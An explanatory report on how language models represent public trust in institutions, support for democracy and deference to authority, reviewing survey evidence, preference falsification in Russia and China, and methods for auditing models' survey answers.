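# Why language models misrepresent public attitudes toward authority, democracy and institutions

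## The attitudes, the surveys and the ways a model speaks about the public

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by predicting how existing text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek run on these models. People use them mostly for work and everyday questions, but also ask them about politics. Social scientists and pollsters ask a model what share of a country's people trust their parliament, or have it fill in a questionnaire as if it were a voter, because that costs far less than interviewing a thousand people. Other users want advice, such as whether a court is likely to treat them fairly or whether a complaint about a police officer is worth filing.

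Language models' answers to questions about leaders, democracy and public bodies often differ from what people tell human interviewers. One possible explanation is that models express more trust in parliaments and courts than the public does, because companies want their chatbots to be polite and safe, and because officials, journalists and academics write much of the text that models learn from. But "attitudes to authority" covers several things that vary separately, and a model can speak about the public in more than one way.

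### Three attitudes

Institutional trust means confidence in named bodies such as parliament, the courts, the police, the government or the press. Interviewers for the World Values Survey, which has run in dozens of countries since 1981, ask about each body separately and offer four answers, from a great deal of confidence to none at all. In Greece in spring 2025, 29.3% of respondents gave one of the two favourable answers about parliament, and 69.5% gave one of the two unfavourable ones. These figures come from *World Values Survey Wave 8* (2025), the results file from diaNEOsis, the Greek research organisation that commissioned the fieldwork. Larger shares of the same respondents gave favourable answers about the courts (46.5%), the police (49.5%) and the universities (72.4%), so "trust in institutions" varies widely by institution even within one country.

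Measuring support for democracy takes at least two questions, because people who rate democracy as a good system may not reject the alternatives. Respondents to the World Values Survey rate several systems from very good to very bad, including democracy, army rule and "having a strong leader who does not have to bother with parliament ...". Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik (2025) review these items in *Artificial Authority* before putting them to six models. They also describe another format, common in regional surveys. Unlike the rating format, it does not let people approve of both democracy and a strongman, because they must choose between two statements: that democracy is always preferable, or that a non-democratic government sometimes is.

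Deference to authority is the value a person places on obedience and loyalty to leaders. A survey can measure it with one question, asking whether "greater respect for authority" would be a good thing, a bad thing, or something the respondent doesn't mind either way. Greeks split almost evenly, with 30.2% answering good, 28.2% bad and 35% indifferent. Psychologists often use longer scales, the best known of which is Bob Altemeyer's right-wing authoritarianism scale. It scores agreement with ten to thirty statements, including one that the country "desperately needs a mighty leader" and others about whether gay people are as healthy and moral as anyone else. A low total can therefore reflect liberal views on sexuality more than resistance to leaders, which matters when the respondent is a chatbot trained not to insult minorities.

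People combine these attitudes in ways that can seem odd. In the same Greek survey, about nine in ten call democracy a good way of governing, according to the English summary by diaNEOsis (2026). Since 69.5% have little or no confidence in parliament, well over half of Greeks must hold both views.

*Africans want elections but don't trust electoral management bodies* (Malephane, Appiah and Sunderland, 2026) analyses 50,961 interviews that the survey network Afrobarometer held in 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025. Among Tunisians, 76% wanted to choose leaders through regular, open and honest elections, but only 48% disapproved of abolishing elections and parliament "so that the president can decide everything". At least 28% of Tunisians therefore wanted elections without rejecting one-man rule. This pattern is not limited to Tunisia. Democracy Digest's *Rift in democratic attitudes opening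 up across the world* reports that in an earlier wave of the World Values Survey, only about a tenth of respondents worldwide called democracy bad, while more than two-fifths favoured strong leaders.

The attitudes also move independently, so a single scale from "for institutions" to "against" could not represent them. Between 2017 and 2025, Greek confidence in parliament rose by 15.1 points, perhaps because the debt crisis had receded. Over the same years, the share calling democracy good fell by 7 points, and approval of a strong leader rose by 8.7 points, to 17.7%.

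### What the surveys currently show

The World Values Survey has the widest reach. Its eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey (WVS)* page. Researchers who test models still often use the seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022. The European Social Survey covers much of Europe roughly every two years, and its respondents rate their trust in parliament, the legal system and the police from 0 to 10. The General Social Survey covers only the United States, and since the 1970s its interviewers have asked how much confidence Americans have in the people running Congress, the Supreme Court and the press. Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, surveys a changing list of countries every year. Regional barometers run similar surveys in Africa, Latin America and the European Union.

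Pew's newest figures, in *Americans are more dissatisfied with how their democracy is working* (Schulman and Wike, 2026), cover 16 high-income countries. They measure satisfaction with the way democracy is working, which differs from both trust and support, since a committed supporter of democracy may be furious about its current state. The AmericasBarometer also has recent US data on attitudes toward strong leaders, which *More Republicans now support “strong leaders” who “bend the rules”* (2026), from the political science site Good Authority, breaks down by party.

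| Public | Question | Share | Fieldwork | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Satisfied with how democracy works | 76% | 2026 | Schulman and Wike |
| United States | Satisfied with how democracy works | 30% | 2026 | Schulman and Wike |
| Greece | Satisfied with how democracy works | 23% | 2026 | Schulman and Wike |
| Greece | Confidence in the government | 27.9% | 2025 | diaNEOsis |
| Greece | A strong leader free of parliament and elections is good | 17.7% | 2025 | diaNEOsis |
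| US Republicans | A strong leader who "bends the rules" is good | 58% | 2025 | Good Authority |
| 38 African countries | Trust the electoral commission somewhat or a lot | 38% | 2024–25 | Malephane and colleagues |
| Tanzania | Disapprove of abolishing elections and parliament | 94% | 2024–25 | Malephane and colleagues |
| South Africa | Disapprove of abolishing elections and parliament | 62% | 2024–25 | Malephane and colleagues |

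Distrust is common. Across OECD countries, 39% of people had high or moderately high trust in their national government in 2023, according to the OECD (2024). The measured level varies by survey. Millet News' *Majority of Greeks do not trust Parliament or Government, Eurobarometer finds* (2026) reports that a Eurobarometer poll in autumn 2025 put Greek distrust of parliament at 78%. That is about eight points above the World Values Survey figure from half a year earlier.

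In most countries, only a minority of people are open to an unchecked leader, though that minority is often large. Pew Research Center's most recent multi-country survey (2024) found a median of 26% open to such a leader across 24 countries, with majorities opposed in all but five. Papers on language models tend to quote older numbers. Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik, for example, compare GPT-4o with the 23% of Americans who favoured a strong leader in 2017. VOA noted that support had risen in eight countries by the 2024 round, including Germany, Mexico and Kenya. A gap between a 2025 model and 2017 public opinion therefore combines the model's error with real change in public opinion.

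These attitudes can change quickly. The share of US Republicans backing a rule-bending leader rose by about 34 points between 2023 and 2025, whereas in 2023 Democrats had been more likely to back one. The president had changed, so answers partly depend on who is in office. The share of South Koreans satisfied with their democracy rose from 28% to 61% in one year, after an impeachment and an early election.

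Wording matters just as much. In Tanzania, 94% reject abolishing elections and parliament. Yet Outside the Beltway's *Faith In Democracy on the Decline* quotes a report that the democracy institute International IDEA found relatively high support there for a strong leader who "doesn't have to bother with parliament or elections", which describes nearly the same kind of government. A model that predicted broad Tanzanian approval of strong leaders would therefore seem well informed when compared with the International IDEA survey but badly biased when compared with the other. Opposition to one alternative to democracy also doesn't reliably indicate opposition to others. allAfrica's *Democracy On Shaky Ground in South Africa* reports that most South Africans reject one-person rule, but fewer than half oppose military rule. In China, more than 90% call a democratic system good, but this figure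 should be treated with caution because people under repression may not answer freely.

### Four things a model can do

A model can speak about the Greek parliament in four ways. It can give its own answer to the confidence question, without being asked to imitate a person or predict public opinion. It can predict what share of Greeks have confidence in parliament. It can act as a synthetic respondent, answering as a person described in the prompt would. This description, called a persona, might be of a left-wing woman of 22 in Thessaloniki who works part-time. Repeating this with 1,200 personas produces an artificial survey. Finally, the model can advise a user who wants to know whether writing to a member of parliament will do any good.

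A model's prediction that confidence is 50% is wrong if the real figure is 29.3%. The model's own answers can't be checked this way, because nobody has established that a chatbot should hold the views of the average Greek. Researchers easily confuse the two. When Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik asked GPT-4o how important nine democratic principles were, such as honest elections and free speech, it gave every one the top score. From its answers on all their scales, they conclude that the model somewhat underplays the authoritarian minority in American opinion. But a single set of answers cannot show a split between a majority and a minority. GPT-4o might estimate quite accurately how many Americans favour a strong leader if asked directly, and finding that out would take a different experiment.

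Synthetic respondents face a harder test because they must reproduce the differences between groups as well as the overall figure. In Greece, 29% of people have confidence in parliament, but the share is 13.8% among those aged 18 to 24 and 36.4% among those aged 55 to 64. It is 24% on the left and 48.2% on the right. A synthetic sample could match the overall figure and still get all of these group figures wrong.

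Giving a model a persona does not reliably bring its answers closer to those of real people. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) had two models answer 31 World Values Survey items, once with no persona and once as real American respondents described by up to eight traits such as age, income and religion. The personas did not clearly improve the overall match with the real answers and in many cases worsened it, with the declines concentrated in a few questions and in underrepresented groups. Both models were small and one was old, so the result may not apply to the strongest current systems. It is still reason enough not to infer how a model will answer with a persona from how it answers without one.

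The advice a model gives is even less closely tied to its survey answers. A model might report the exact level of distrust in Greece and still refer every user to a government ministry. It might also rate parliaments highly in its own answers, yet correctly warn a user that a particular court is slow and biased. Neither behaviour follows from an error in the survey answers, and each needs to be checked separately.

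### How a model comes to answer as it does

Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, including web pages, books, news, forums and computer code. They adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it predicts the next fragment of a word as well as possible. The result is a base model, which only continues text. If a prompt opens with "Most Greeks think their parliament is", a base model adds whatever its training text makes likely. Educated people and professional writers produce far more of that text than others do, some languages hardly appear, and in some countries the state controls much of what the press prints, so the text is far from a random sample of the public.

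A base model makes a poor assistant because it may answer a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on example conversations, written by people or other models, that show how an assistant should reply. The model learns to imitate the tone and content of these examples, including how they handle political questions.

Next, developers train the model on preferences. Paid raters see two answers to the same request and pick the better one. Developers usually train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the main model so that its answers score well with the second. AI systems now do some of the comparisons. Raters' choices reflect both their own opinions and the company's instructions, and it can be hard to tell which explains a given choice.

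Those instructions belong to a wider set of written behaviour rules, which might say, for instance, that the assistant should not take sides on contested political questions or should refer users to reliable sources. The company applies these rules through guidelines for raters, AI judges that grade answers against the written text, and standing instructions placed before each conversation. A rule of even-handedness might pull answers towards the middle of every scale, and a preference for reliable sources might in practice mean a preference for official ones.

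A model that has had this further training is called a tuned model. If the base model overstates trust in the courts, the text it was trained on is a likely cause. If only the tuned model makes this error, the examples, raters or rules are likelier causes. Companies seldom release the base versions of their strongest systems, so outsiders can make this comparison mainly on open models.

### What a pro-institutional push would look like

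The hypothesis is that models overstate people's attachment to institutions because of something in how the models are made. Its strong form predicts errors in the same direction on trust, support for democracy and deference, in all four uses. Evidence for it would be estimates of trust that are higher than current human data in both trusting and distrusting countries, across several languages and wordings, with the error appearing or growing at an identifiable stage of training.

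Several patterns would count against the idea that models lean toward deference to institutions. The most obvious is error in the opposite direction, such as underestimating how many people trust the police. Another is a split between the attitudes. If models' answers favor democracy more strongly than the public's do but place less value on obedience, they show a liberal lean rather than deference to institutions. If an error reverses direction with the language of the question or the order of the answers, that suggests it comes from how the question was asked rather than from a settled tendency.

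Two other patterns can be mistaken for the push. One is a tendency to give answers close to the average. The median satisfaction with democracy in Pew's 16 countries is 45%. A model that gave that figure for every country would overstate Greek satisfaction by 22 points and understate Swedish satisfaction by 31, and an auditor who looked only at Greece would report a pro-institutional bias. The other pattern comes from outdated training data. A model that had learned Pew's 2025 figures and nothing later would put American satisfaction 7 points too high and South Korean satisfaction 33 points too low. It would appear biased in favour of the American system and against the South Korean one, although old text would have caused both errors.

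## Choosing the human data to compare with, including data from authoritarian countries

An auditor measures a model's error by subtracting a human figure from the model's, so any mistake in the human figure becomes part of the model's measured error. Two reputable surveys of Greece, half a year apart, differed by about eight points on distrust of parliament. In Russia and China, estimates of support for the leader can differ by more than twenty points depending on how researchers ask. With a gap that size, the same prediction can look too favourable to the government or too hostile to it, depending on which estimate the auditor uses.

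### Who answers, and when

Polls record the views of only those people who agree to take part. People who distrust public bodies refuse more often, and some may think the interviewer is an official. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) shows that Afrobarometer's respondents vary widely in who they think is behind the survey.

Suppose 40% of a population trusts the government. Of those who trust it, 60% agree to an interview, compared with 40% of the others. For every 1,000 people approached, interviewers speak to 240 who trust the government and 240 who don't, so measured trust is 50%. Compared with this poll, a model that correctly predicted 40% would appear ten points too low. The standard remedy is to weight the sample by age, sex and education, but this helps only to the extent that those traits correlate with trust.

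Real refusal rates are high enough for this to matter. *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?* (Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues, 2023) reports surveys by the Levada Center, which Blair and colleagues call Russia's only independent polling agency. In June 2021, 54% of the people Levada contacted cooperated, and 69% of respondents said they supported Vladimir Putin's activities as president. In June 2022, four months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, 43% cooperated and 84% supported him. So of every 100 people contacted, about 37 declared support in 2021 and 36 in 2022, while the number who took part without declaring support fell from 17 to 7. In principle, critics who stopped talking to pollsters could account for the whole rise. They probably don't, because cooperation was nearly as low in November 2020, at 45%, when support was only 63%. But the published figures don't rule out that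 refusals explain part of the rise.

Other people take part but skip the dangerous questions. *In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) compares how often people answer "don't know", or give no answer, when asked to assess the regime and when asked harmless political questions. A large difference suggests that some people are keeping quiet, but a small one is harder to interpret because frightened people may express support for the regime instead of skipping the question. Shamaileh (2024), in *On the measurement of preference falsification using nonresponse rates*, simulated answers under varying levels of repression, and the results are evidence against using nonresponse as a stand-in for false answers.

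Survey data can also go out of date quickly. Putin's declared support rose by 21 points between November 2020 and June 2022, and IStories (2024) cites monthly Levada polls that put it at 85–87% in 2024. An auditor who used the November 2020 figure would wrongly judge an accurate prediction for 2024 to be far too pro-government. Opinions of historical figures can change too. The share of Russians with a favourable view of Stalin rose from 45% to 60% between 2015 and 2021.

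### What respondents mean by "democracy"

Two people can sincerely call democracy good and have different systems in mind. China's government describes its one-party system as a democracy, so a Chinese respondent who rates democracy highly may be endorsing the existing system. A model's prediction of low Chinese support for competitive elections would be consistent with that answer.

Established democracies differ too. *Survey measures of democratic attitudes and social desirability bias* (Magalhães and Aarslew, 2025) reviews work showing that people in France, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom put more weight on elections than on liberal safeguards. It also cites evidence that the word "democracy" makes countries harder to compare and can raise reported support, perhaps because it brings an ideal to mind.

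Some surveys ask about specific features of democracy rather than relying on the word alone. The European Social Survey asks respondents to rate, from 0 to 10, how important features such as free elections, media freedom and minority rights are for democracy. Pew has asked similar questions, and Ożegalska-Łukasik and Łukasik note that fair courts and gender equality usually get stronger support than opposition rights or a free press. A model that gives every principle the top score, as GPT-4o did, will therefore be further from the public on some principles than on others, and an average across principles would hide this.

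Importance ratings also have a limit, since respondents give up nothing by calling something important. Northwestern University (2026) describes an experiment in which financial interests often outweighed Americans' commitment to democratic norms. Some people may also be unsure what the alternatives involve. According to PoliSciData, Calvert Jones and Michael Cowan found in 2026 that civic lessons spelling out the contrast between democracy and autocracy reduced ambivalent attitudes towards the two. So some survey respondents who want both elections and a leader above parliament may hold a settled view, while others may not have thought about the conflict.

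An auditor can't fix any of this afterward. The best option is to ask the model survey questions in their exact wording, and to prefer questions that name an institution or an act, such as abolishing parliament, over those that only name a political system.

### False answers and how to detect them

Fear creates a different problem, in which respondents understand the question but answer it untruthfully. The scholar Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for stating a view one does not hold, in public or to an interviewer. He used the idea to explain why the Soviet Union declined so fast after seeming secure.

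Blair and colleagues argue that this kind of bias arises only when respondents have some person or body in mind, believe it could find out their answer, think it prefers a particular answer, and expect some harm from giving a different one. A Russian may well meet all four conditions when a stranger asks about Putin, but someone in Stockholm who is asked about parliament probably expects no penalty for complaining.

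A list experiment lets people respond honestly to a sensitive statement without revealing their individual views. Researchers randomly divide a sample into two groups. People in the first group see three harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which ones. The second group does the same with a sensitive statement added to the list, such as "I support the leader". Because the groups are random, both should agree with the harmless statements about equally often, so any difference between their average counts should come from the added statement.

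Suppose the three-item list averages 1.80 and the four-item list 2.45. The difference is 0.65, so an estimated 65% support the leader. If 92% say yes when asked directly, the gap is 27 points. By this estimate, 35% of people don't support the leader, so about three-quarters of them (27 out of 35) would be claiming support they don't feel.

Now suppose a model predicts 80%. An auditor who compared this with the direct answers would find it 12 points too low and report a bias against the government, while one who compared it with the list would find it 15 points too high and report a bias in the government's favour.

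The subtraction is valid only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they answer the others. The method doesn't hide the answers of anyone who agrees with every item or with none, so designers try to choose harmless statements that few people would all accept or all reject. In face-to-face interviews in China, some respondents have counted the items on their fingers in front of the interviewer.

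Lists are also very noisy, because only half the sample sees the sensitive statement and answers to the harmless ones add variation to the count. Blair and colleagues calculate that with 2,000 respondents, the standard error is typically 1.1 percentage points for a direct question and 4.1 for a list. A list would need 28,000 respondents to be as precise as the direct question. In the example above, a list with 2,000 respondents would put support anywhere between about 57% and 73%.

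If enough people lie, a direct question can give an answer further from the truth than a list experiment does, even though the direct answer is more precise. *Errata*, a note on the same article, gives corrected thresholds of 5.6 points of bias for a sample of 1,000 and 3.9 points for 2,000. Below those levels, the direct question will usually come closer. Asking each respondent about two different lists roughly halves the variance, which lowers the thresholds.

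Blair and colleagues estimated how much people misreport by comparing 264 list experiments with direct questions on the same subjects. In the 21 experiments on support for authoritarian regimes and leaders, direct answers exceeded the list estimates by an average of 14.2 points, with a 95% interval from 7 to 21. In 13 others, where researchers expected people to hide criticism or opposition, direct answers were about 8 points lower than the list estimates, though the 95% interval reaches zero.

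The average bias is a poor guide to any single country. Half of all true biases in support for authoritarian regimes are estimated to lie between 4.5 and 23.9 points, with a 95% range of −14 to +42. An auditor who subtracted 14 points from every poll from an autocracy would overcorrect in some countries and undercorrect in others.

### Russia

Early results from Russia suggested little falsification. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, ran list experiments in early 2015 and estimated Putin's support at about 80%, within 10 points of the direct answers. In one experiment, respondents shown a list of three other politicians supported 1.11 of them on average. Those whose list also included Putin supported 1.92, which implies 81% support for Putin, compared with 86% when respondents were asked directly.

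The same team repeated the exercise in 2020, after the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned, and in 2021, after he was arrested. The gap had grown to between 9 and 23 points. The researchers had also run placebo lists, which replace Putin with someone Russians have no obvious reason to lie about, such as Cuba's former leader Fidel Castro. Without these lists, the larger gap would suggest that Russians had become more afraid.

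| Fieldwork | Person | Direct answer | List estimate | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2015 | Putin | 86% | 81% | 5 |
| 2015 | Castro | 60% | 51% | 9 |
| March 2021 | Putin | 63% | 40–44% | 19–23 |
| March 2021 | Castro | 56% | 34% | 22 |
| March 2021 | Navalny | 22% | 23% | −1 |
| June 2021 | Leonid Brezhnev | 61% | 39% | 22 |
| June 2022 | Putin | 84% | 63% | 21 |
| June 2022 | Castro | 54% | 40% | 14 |

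Castro's support appeared to fall on the list by about as much as Putin's. Frye and colleagues attribute most of this to artificial deflation, a tendency to undercount as a list gets longer. Putin's gap was about the same as Castro's in March 2021 and 7 points larger in June 2022, a difference well within the margins of error. In June 2022 the team also tried lists of everyday statements, such as "I am satisfied with my income level", in place of politicians. The gaps grew to 29 points for Putin and 31 for Castro, but again showed no sign that people were hiding their views more about Putin.

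Navalny's results are harder to interpret because his direct and list figures nearly match. If lists undercount support for everyone, he had more support than people admitted, which would be unsurprising just after his arrest. If they don't, Russians were lying about Castro and Brezhnev but answering honestly about Navalny, which is hard to believe. The researchers conclude that Putin was probably about as popular as the polls suggested, though they can't rule out some exaggeration.

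Titova, Canen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealed and Concealed Repression*, also say that falsification may be more limited than scholars usually assume. They use monthly approval of the Russian opposition from VCIOM, a pollster they acknowledge has connections to the regime. Approval tends to be lower after months with more visible repression, with a correlation of −0.475. They interpret this as the public thinking less of activists the state has punished. But the same pattern would appear if respondents who had seen those punishments answered more cautiously, so it is hard to tell from these data how limited falsification is.

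### China

The largest gaps come from China. Political scientists ran two online surveys there in June and November 2020, each with about 2,000 people, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, income and province. They asked about the same statements both directly and in lists.

In June, 94% said directly that they supported Xi Jinping's leadership, and 86% that China's system of government was best. The list estimates were 65–70% for Xi and just over 50% for the system. Across the questions on support, people overstated it by an average of 25 to 29 points. The researchers think even the list estimates of support are too high, since people who worry about online surveillance may not trust a list either. Among those who said directly that they wouldn't protest, 8% cited fear of repression, but the list estimate was that fear held back nearly 40% of all respondents.

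Unlike the Russian work, the published article reports no placebo list, so it's unclear how much of the gap comes from undercounting. Undercounting can't explain everything, because it would have lowered the fear figure as well. Careless answering might, because Frye and colleagues mention a model in which random mistakes pull list estimates towards 50%, and all these Chinese estimates moved that way. But the Chinese analysis focused on respondents whose completion times fell between the 10th and 90th percentiles, and its results held when the researchers excluded inattentive people, so carelessness is a less likely explanation for so large a gap.

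The method also changes the measured differences between groups. When asked directly, the Han majority were less likely than ethnic minorities to say they supported Xi. On the lists, Han support was about 20 points higher than minority support. If the lists are right, minorities were hiding their views because they had more to fear. An auditor who compared synthetic Han and minority respondents with the direct answers would then score the model higher for getting the difference backwards.

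Other Chinese studies found smaller gaps or none. *Self-Censorship in Authoritarian States* (Robinson and Tannenberg, 2018) included four list experiments in a web survey and found evidence of falsification, but its sample was younger, richer and better educated than China's population. Another study estimated that survey answers exaggerated trust in central and local government by 5 to 14 points, while list experiments inside China's World Values Survey found no exaggeration. Critics of that last result note that the interviews were face to face and that the lists included items an interviewer could have checked.

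Other evidence of falsification doesn't depend on list experiments. In 2006 the Communist Party dismissed its Shanghai chief while a national survey was being conducted in the city. The share of Shanghai respondents who agreed that it is always correct to follow the government rose from 67% before the dismissal to 83% after it. Over the same period, support measured through less direct questions fell. If support had really grown, both measures should have risen, so falsification is the more likely explanation for the increase, at least in Shanghai just after the purge.

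### Do people in democracies lie about democracy?

Researchers have long suspected a milder version of the problem in free countries, where people might praise democracy because it sounds respectable. Magalhães and Aarslew tested this with data from 24 European countries. During the pandemic, six of these countries switched the European Social Survey from face-to-face interviews to questionnaires that people filled in alone. If respondents had been overstating their support for democracy to impress interviewers, support should have dropped in those six countries relative to the rest, but on most questions it didn't. The only sizeable drop, 0.79 points on the 0–10 scale, was in the importance of protecting minority rights, and it narrowly missed statistical significance.

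Britain and Finland ran both formats side by side. People who answered alone were less accepting of "a strong leader who is above the law", by 0.27 points in Britain and 1.03 in Finland. If people were hiding authoritarian sympathies from interviewers, those who answered alone would have been more accepting. In Britain they also rated democracy and its principles slightly lower, so a more likely explanation is that people agree less readily with everything when they answer alone.

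A third test, which used a pair of lists in Portugal, also found no concealed support for letting the government ignore court rulings, but with only 379 participants it could easily have missed a bias of several percentage points. Together, the three tests give an auditor good reason to use direct answers for European democracies, provided that the question put to the model matches the survey's format as well as its wording.

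### Direct answers, corrected answers or a range

The right human data for comparison depend partly on the question put to the model. If a prompt asks what share of Chinese people would tell a pollster that they support Xi, the correct comparison for June 2020 is the 94% who said so when asked directly, even if many of them were lying. Direct answers are also the right comparison for a synthetic respondent meant to reproduce a survey interview, since the survey recorded frightened people's cautious answers too. An auditor who uses direct answers should report who ran the survey, when and in what format, the exact wording, and the shares who refused or said "don't know". A close match may show only that the model repeats a published figure, possibly one it learned from state media in its training text.

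An auditor who wants to know what people privately believe needs a corrected figure, and has to show how much of it comes from the correction. For a list experiment, that means reporting the figure from direct questioning alongside the estimate, with the margin of error, the sample and the result of any placebo list. Other corrections need even more explanation. *Measuring Political Support Under Censorship*, a 2026 preprint on Iran, starts from opponents of the Islamic Republic who named a political figure in a survey. Its adjustments raise Reza Pahlavi's share among them from 59% to 77%. The 18-point increase combines an allowance for respondents misstating their views, assumed growth over time and evidence from protests, so a reader who doubts any one of these can't use the total.

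A range is a safer reference than a single figure for private opinion in most authoritarian countries. In the earlier example, the range would run from 65% to 92%, or from about 57% if it includes the list's margin of error. A prediction of 80% would then count as neither too high nor too low, while 40% or 98% would still be an error. The auditor should report both ends, where each comes from, and whether the direction of the model's error depends on which end is used. But a range this wide can hide a real bias of ten or fifteen points, so a claim that models favour governments also needs evidence from countries where the human figure is more certain than in China.

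*Towards global equity in political polarization research* (2025) warns that replication data from authoritarian countries can endanger respondents unless researchers anonymise it carefully. The model's output doesn't carry this risk, but for the human data, totals are often safer to release than individual records.

The auditor should choose between the list experiment and the direct poll before seeing the model's answers. Otherwise it is too easy to find a pro-government bias by using the list experiment, or an anti-government bias by using the poll.

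## Asking the model and measuring the gap

One model can give an auditor very different figures for the same public, depending on how the answers are collected. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, put 143 World Values Survey questions to four small models and measured how far their average answers lay from those of real publics. When Mistral reasoned in writing first and Libovický sampled its answers many times, it came about as close to Americans as other Western publics do. The distance grew more than eightfold when the model could produce only its most probable wording, which put it much further from Americans than Germany is from Iran, the widest gap among the six countries compared.

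### Ways of asking

A common method is to show the model a question with options labelled A to D, end the prompt at "Answer:", and record the probability the model gives each letter of coming next. Researchers rescale these probabilities to add up to 100% and treat them like poll results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) used this method in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. It takes little computation and suits base models, but tuned models often put nearly all the probability on one letter. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, found this for 17 of 18 pairs of yes/no questions put to a small Qwen model. The probabilities then show which answer the model favours but give almost no information about how a public divides.

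Repeated sampling works with any chatbot. The auditor asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts the answers. But the counts may not match how the public is divided. A model that would correctly estimate that 60% of Americans hold a view may still give the majority answer every time.

An auditor can also ask the model directly what percentage of a group would choose each option. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared this method with repeated sampling in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*. Their human data came from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They paired each of 84 policy questions with each of 20 groups defined by race, gender and ideology, such as conservative white women, making 1,680 pairs. For each pair, GPT-4o mini either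 answered 20 times as a random member of the group or gave a single set of percentages.

The stated percentages had a more accurate mean than the 20 individual answers in 73% of cases and a smaller overall error in 77%. The two methods differed even more in spread. The standard deviation of the individual answers averaged 0.42 scale points below the human one, often because all 20 answers were identical, while the stated percentages were too spread out by only 0.04. Individual answers could do better where almost everyone in a group agreed.

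The errors in the stated percentages were also partly predictable. On new questions, a regression using only the question and the group explained about half the variation in overall error, but none of the variation in error on individual answers. The model's estimates of the mean were worse for ideologically extreme groups, especially conservative ones, which matters for questions about authority. Gong and colleagues tested only one small model. Its training data ended seven months after the survey's release, so some of its accuracy may come from having seen the results in training.

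*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) made a wider comparison of eight methods on ten open models, using 32 million simulated answers about politics in the United States and Germany. Letter and first-word probabilities generally did worst, while stated percentages matched groups well in all four surveys. The team also had models answer in free text and then sort their own answers into the survey's options. For the larger models, free text and forced choice were about equally stable when the options changed order or labels. Agreement was 0.76 for free text and 0.74 for forced choice, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.27 for first-word probabilities. This stability doesn't show how a model would talk to a user, since closed answers are a weak guide to realistic ones.

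Group percentages don't show whether the people who distrust parliament also distrust the courts. To find out, an auditor needs synthetic respondents, usually simulated with one persona per call to the model. *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels* (Doudkin, 2026) tested panels of 500 personas, each with four traits, on questions that allow several answers. Across the three surveys with the best-matched human data, 66 of 128 answer options received no selections. With two of the five models, no synthetic American reported visiting an emergency room, though 22% of real respondents did.

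Doudkin also asked the same models, without any persona, what share of the population would choose each option. The average error was 6.3 points, compared with 12.4 for the panels. A panel total that matches a published survey is therefore weak evidence that the personas are realistic, because a model may produce an equally good total without them.

Researchers also choose which language to ask in. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 in seven languages, covering 13 countries. Translating the questions changed the models' answers but, on average, hardly brought them closer to the answers of people interviewed in that language. Qwen3's answers moved further away. Asking how someone from a named country would answer worked better.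 For GPT-5.4, it reduced the distance between the model's answers and people's from 0.34 to 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. For Claude, it worked no better than telling the model to answer as a person from that country.

Questions about institutional trust and democracy were among the hardest. GPT-5.4 exaggerated how far trust in India exceeds the world average and pulled several distrustful countries towards the middle. It also understated China's high trust, though fear may have inflated the human figure there. This pattern looks more like patchy knowledge of particular countries than a consistent bias towards trust in institutions. The design may also understate what the models know. The 21,008 answers work out at one per question, country and prompt, so Wedgwood and colleagues were comparing a single answer with the answers of a whole public. Every prompt, including the one asking for a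 forecast, also told the model to pick the option that "best matches your view" if it was unsure.

### Measuring the difference

Suppose a survey asks how much confidence people have in parliament. The human answers below are invented, but 30% are favourable, as in the Greek answers. The last column shows what a model with no information might produce.

| Answer | Score | People | Model | Even split |
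|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 4 | 5% | 2% | 25% |
| Quite a lot | 3 | 25% | 48% | 25% |
| Not very much | 2 | 40% | 45% | 25% |
| None at all | 1 | 30% | 5% | 25% |

The mean score is 2.05 for people and 2.47 for the model. The level shift is the difference between these means, 0.42, divided by the standard deviation of the human answers, 0.86. That gives 0.49, so the model overstates confidence by about half a standard deviation. Dividing by the standard deviation makes questions with different scales comparable.

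The variance ratio is the variance of the model's answers divided by that of the human answers, here 0.39 / 0.75 = 0.52. A ratio below 1 means variance compression, which occurs here because the model's answers cluster in the two middle options.

Total variation distance is half the sum of the differences between the two columns. The differences are 3, 23, 5 and 25 points, which add up to 56, so the distance is 0.28. This means 28% of the people would have to change their answers to match the model's. The measure treats all changes alike, whether someone moves from "none at all" to "not very much" or all the way to "a great deal".

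Wasserstein distance also counts how far people would have to move along the scale to match the model. For an ordered scale, the auditor adds up the shares choosing each answer, starting from the top. Among people, 5% chose the top answer, 30% one of the top two and 70% one of the top three. For the model, the shares are 2%, 50% and 95%. The gaps of 3, 20 and 25 points add up to 48, so the average person would have to move 0.48 steps. This is slightly more than the difference in means, where the few moves down partly cancel the more numerous moves up. Some researchers divide the result by the length of the scale, here three steps, which gives 0.16.

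| Measure | Model | Even split |
|---|---|---|
| Level shift | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Variance ratio | 0.52 | 1.67 |
| Total variation distance | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.48 | 0.45 |

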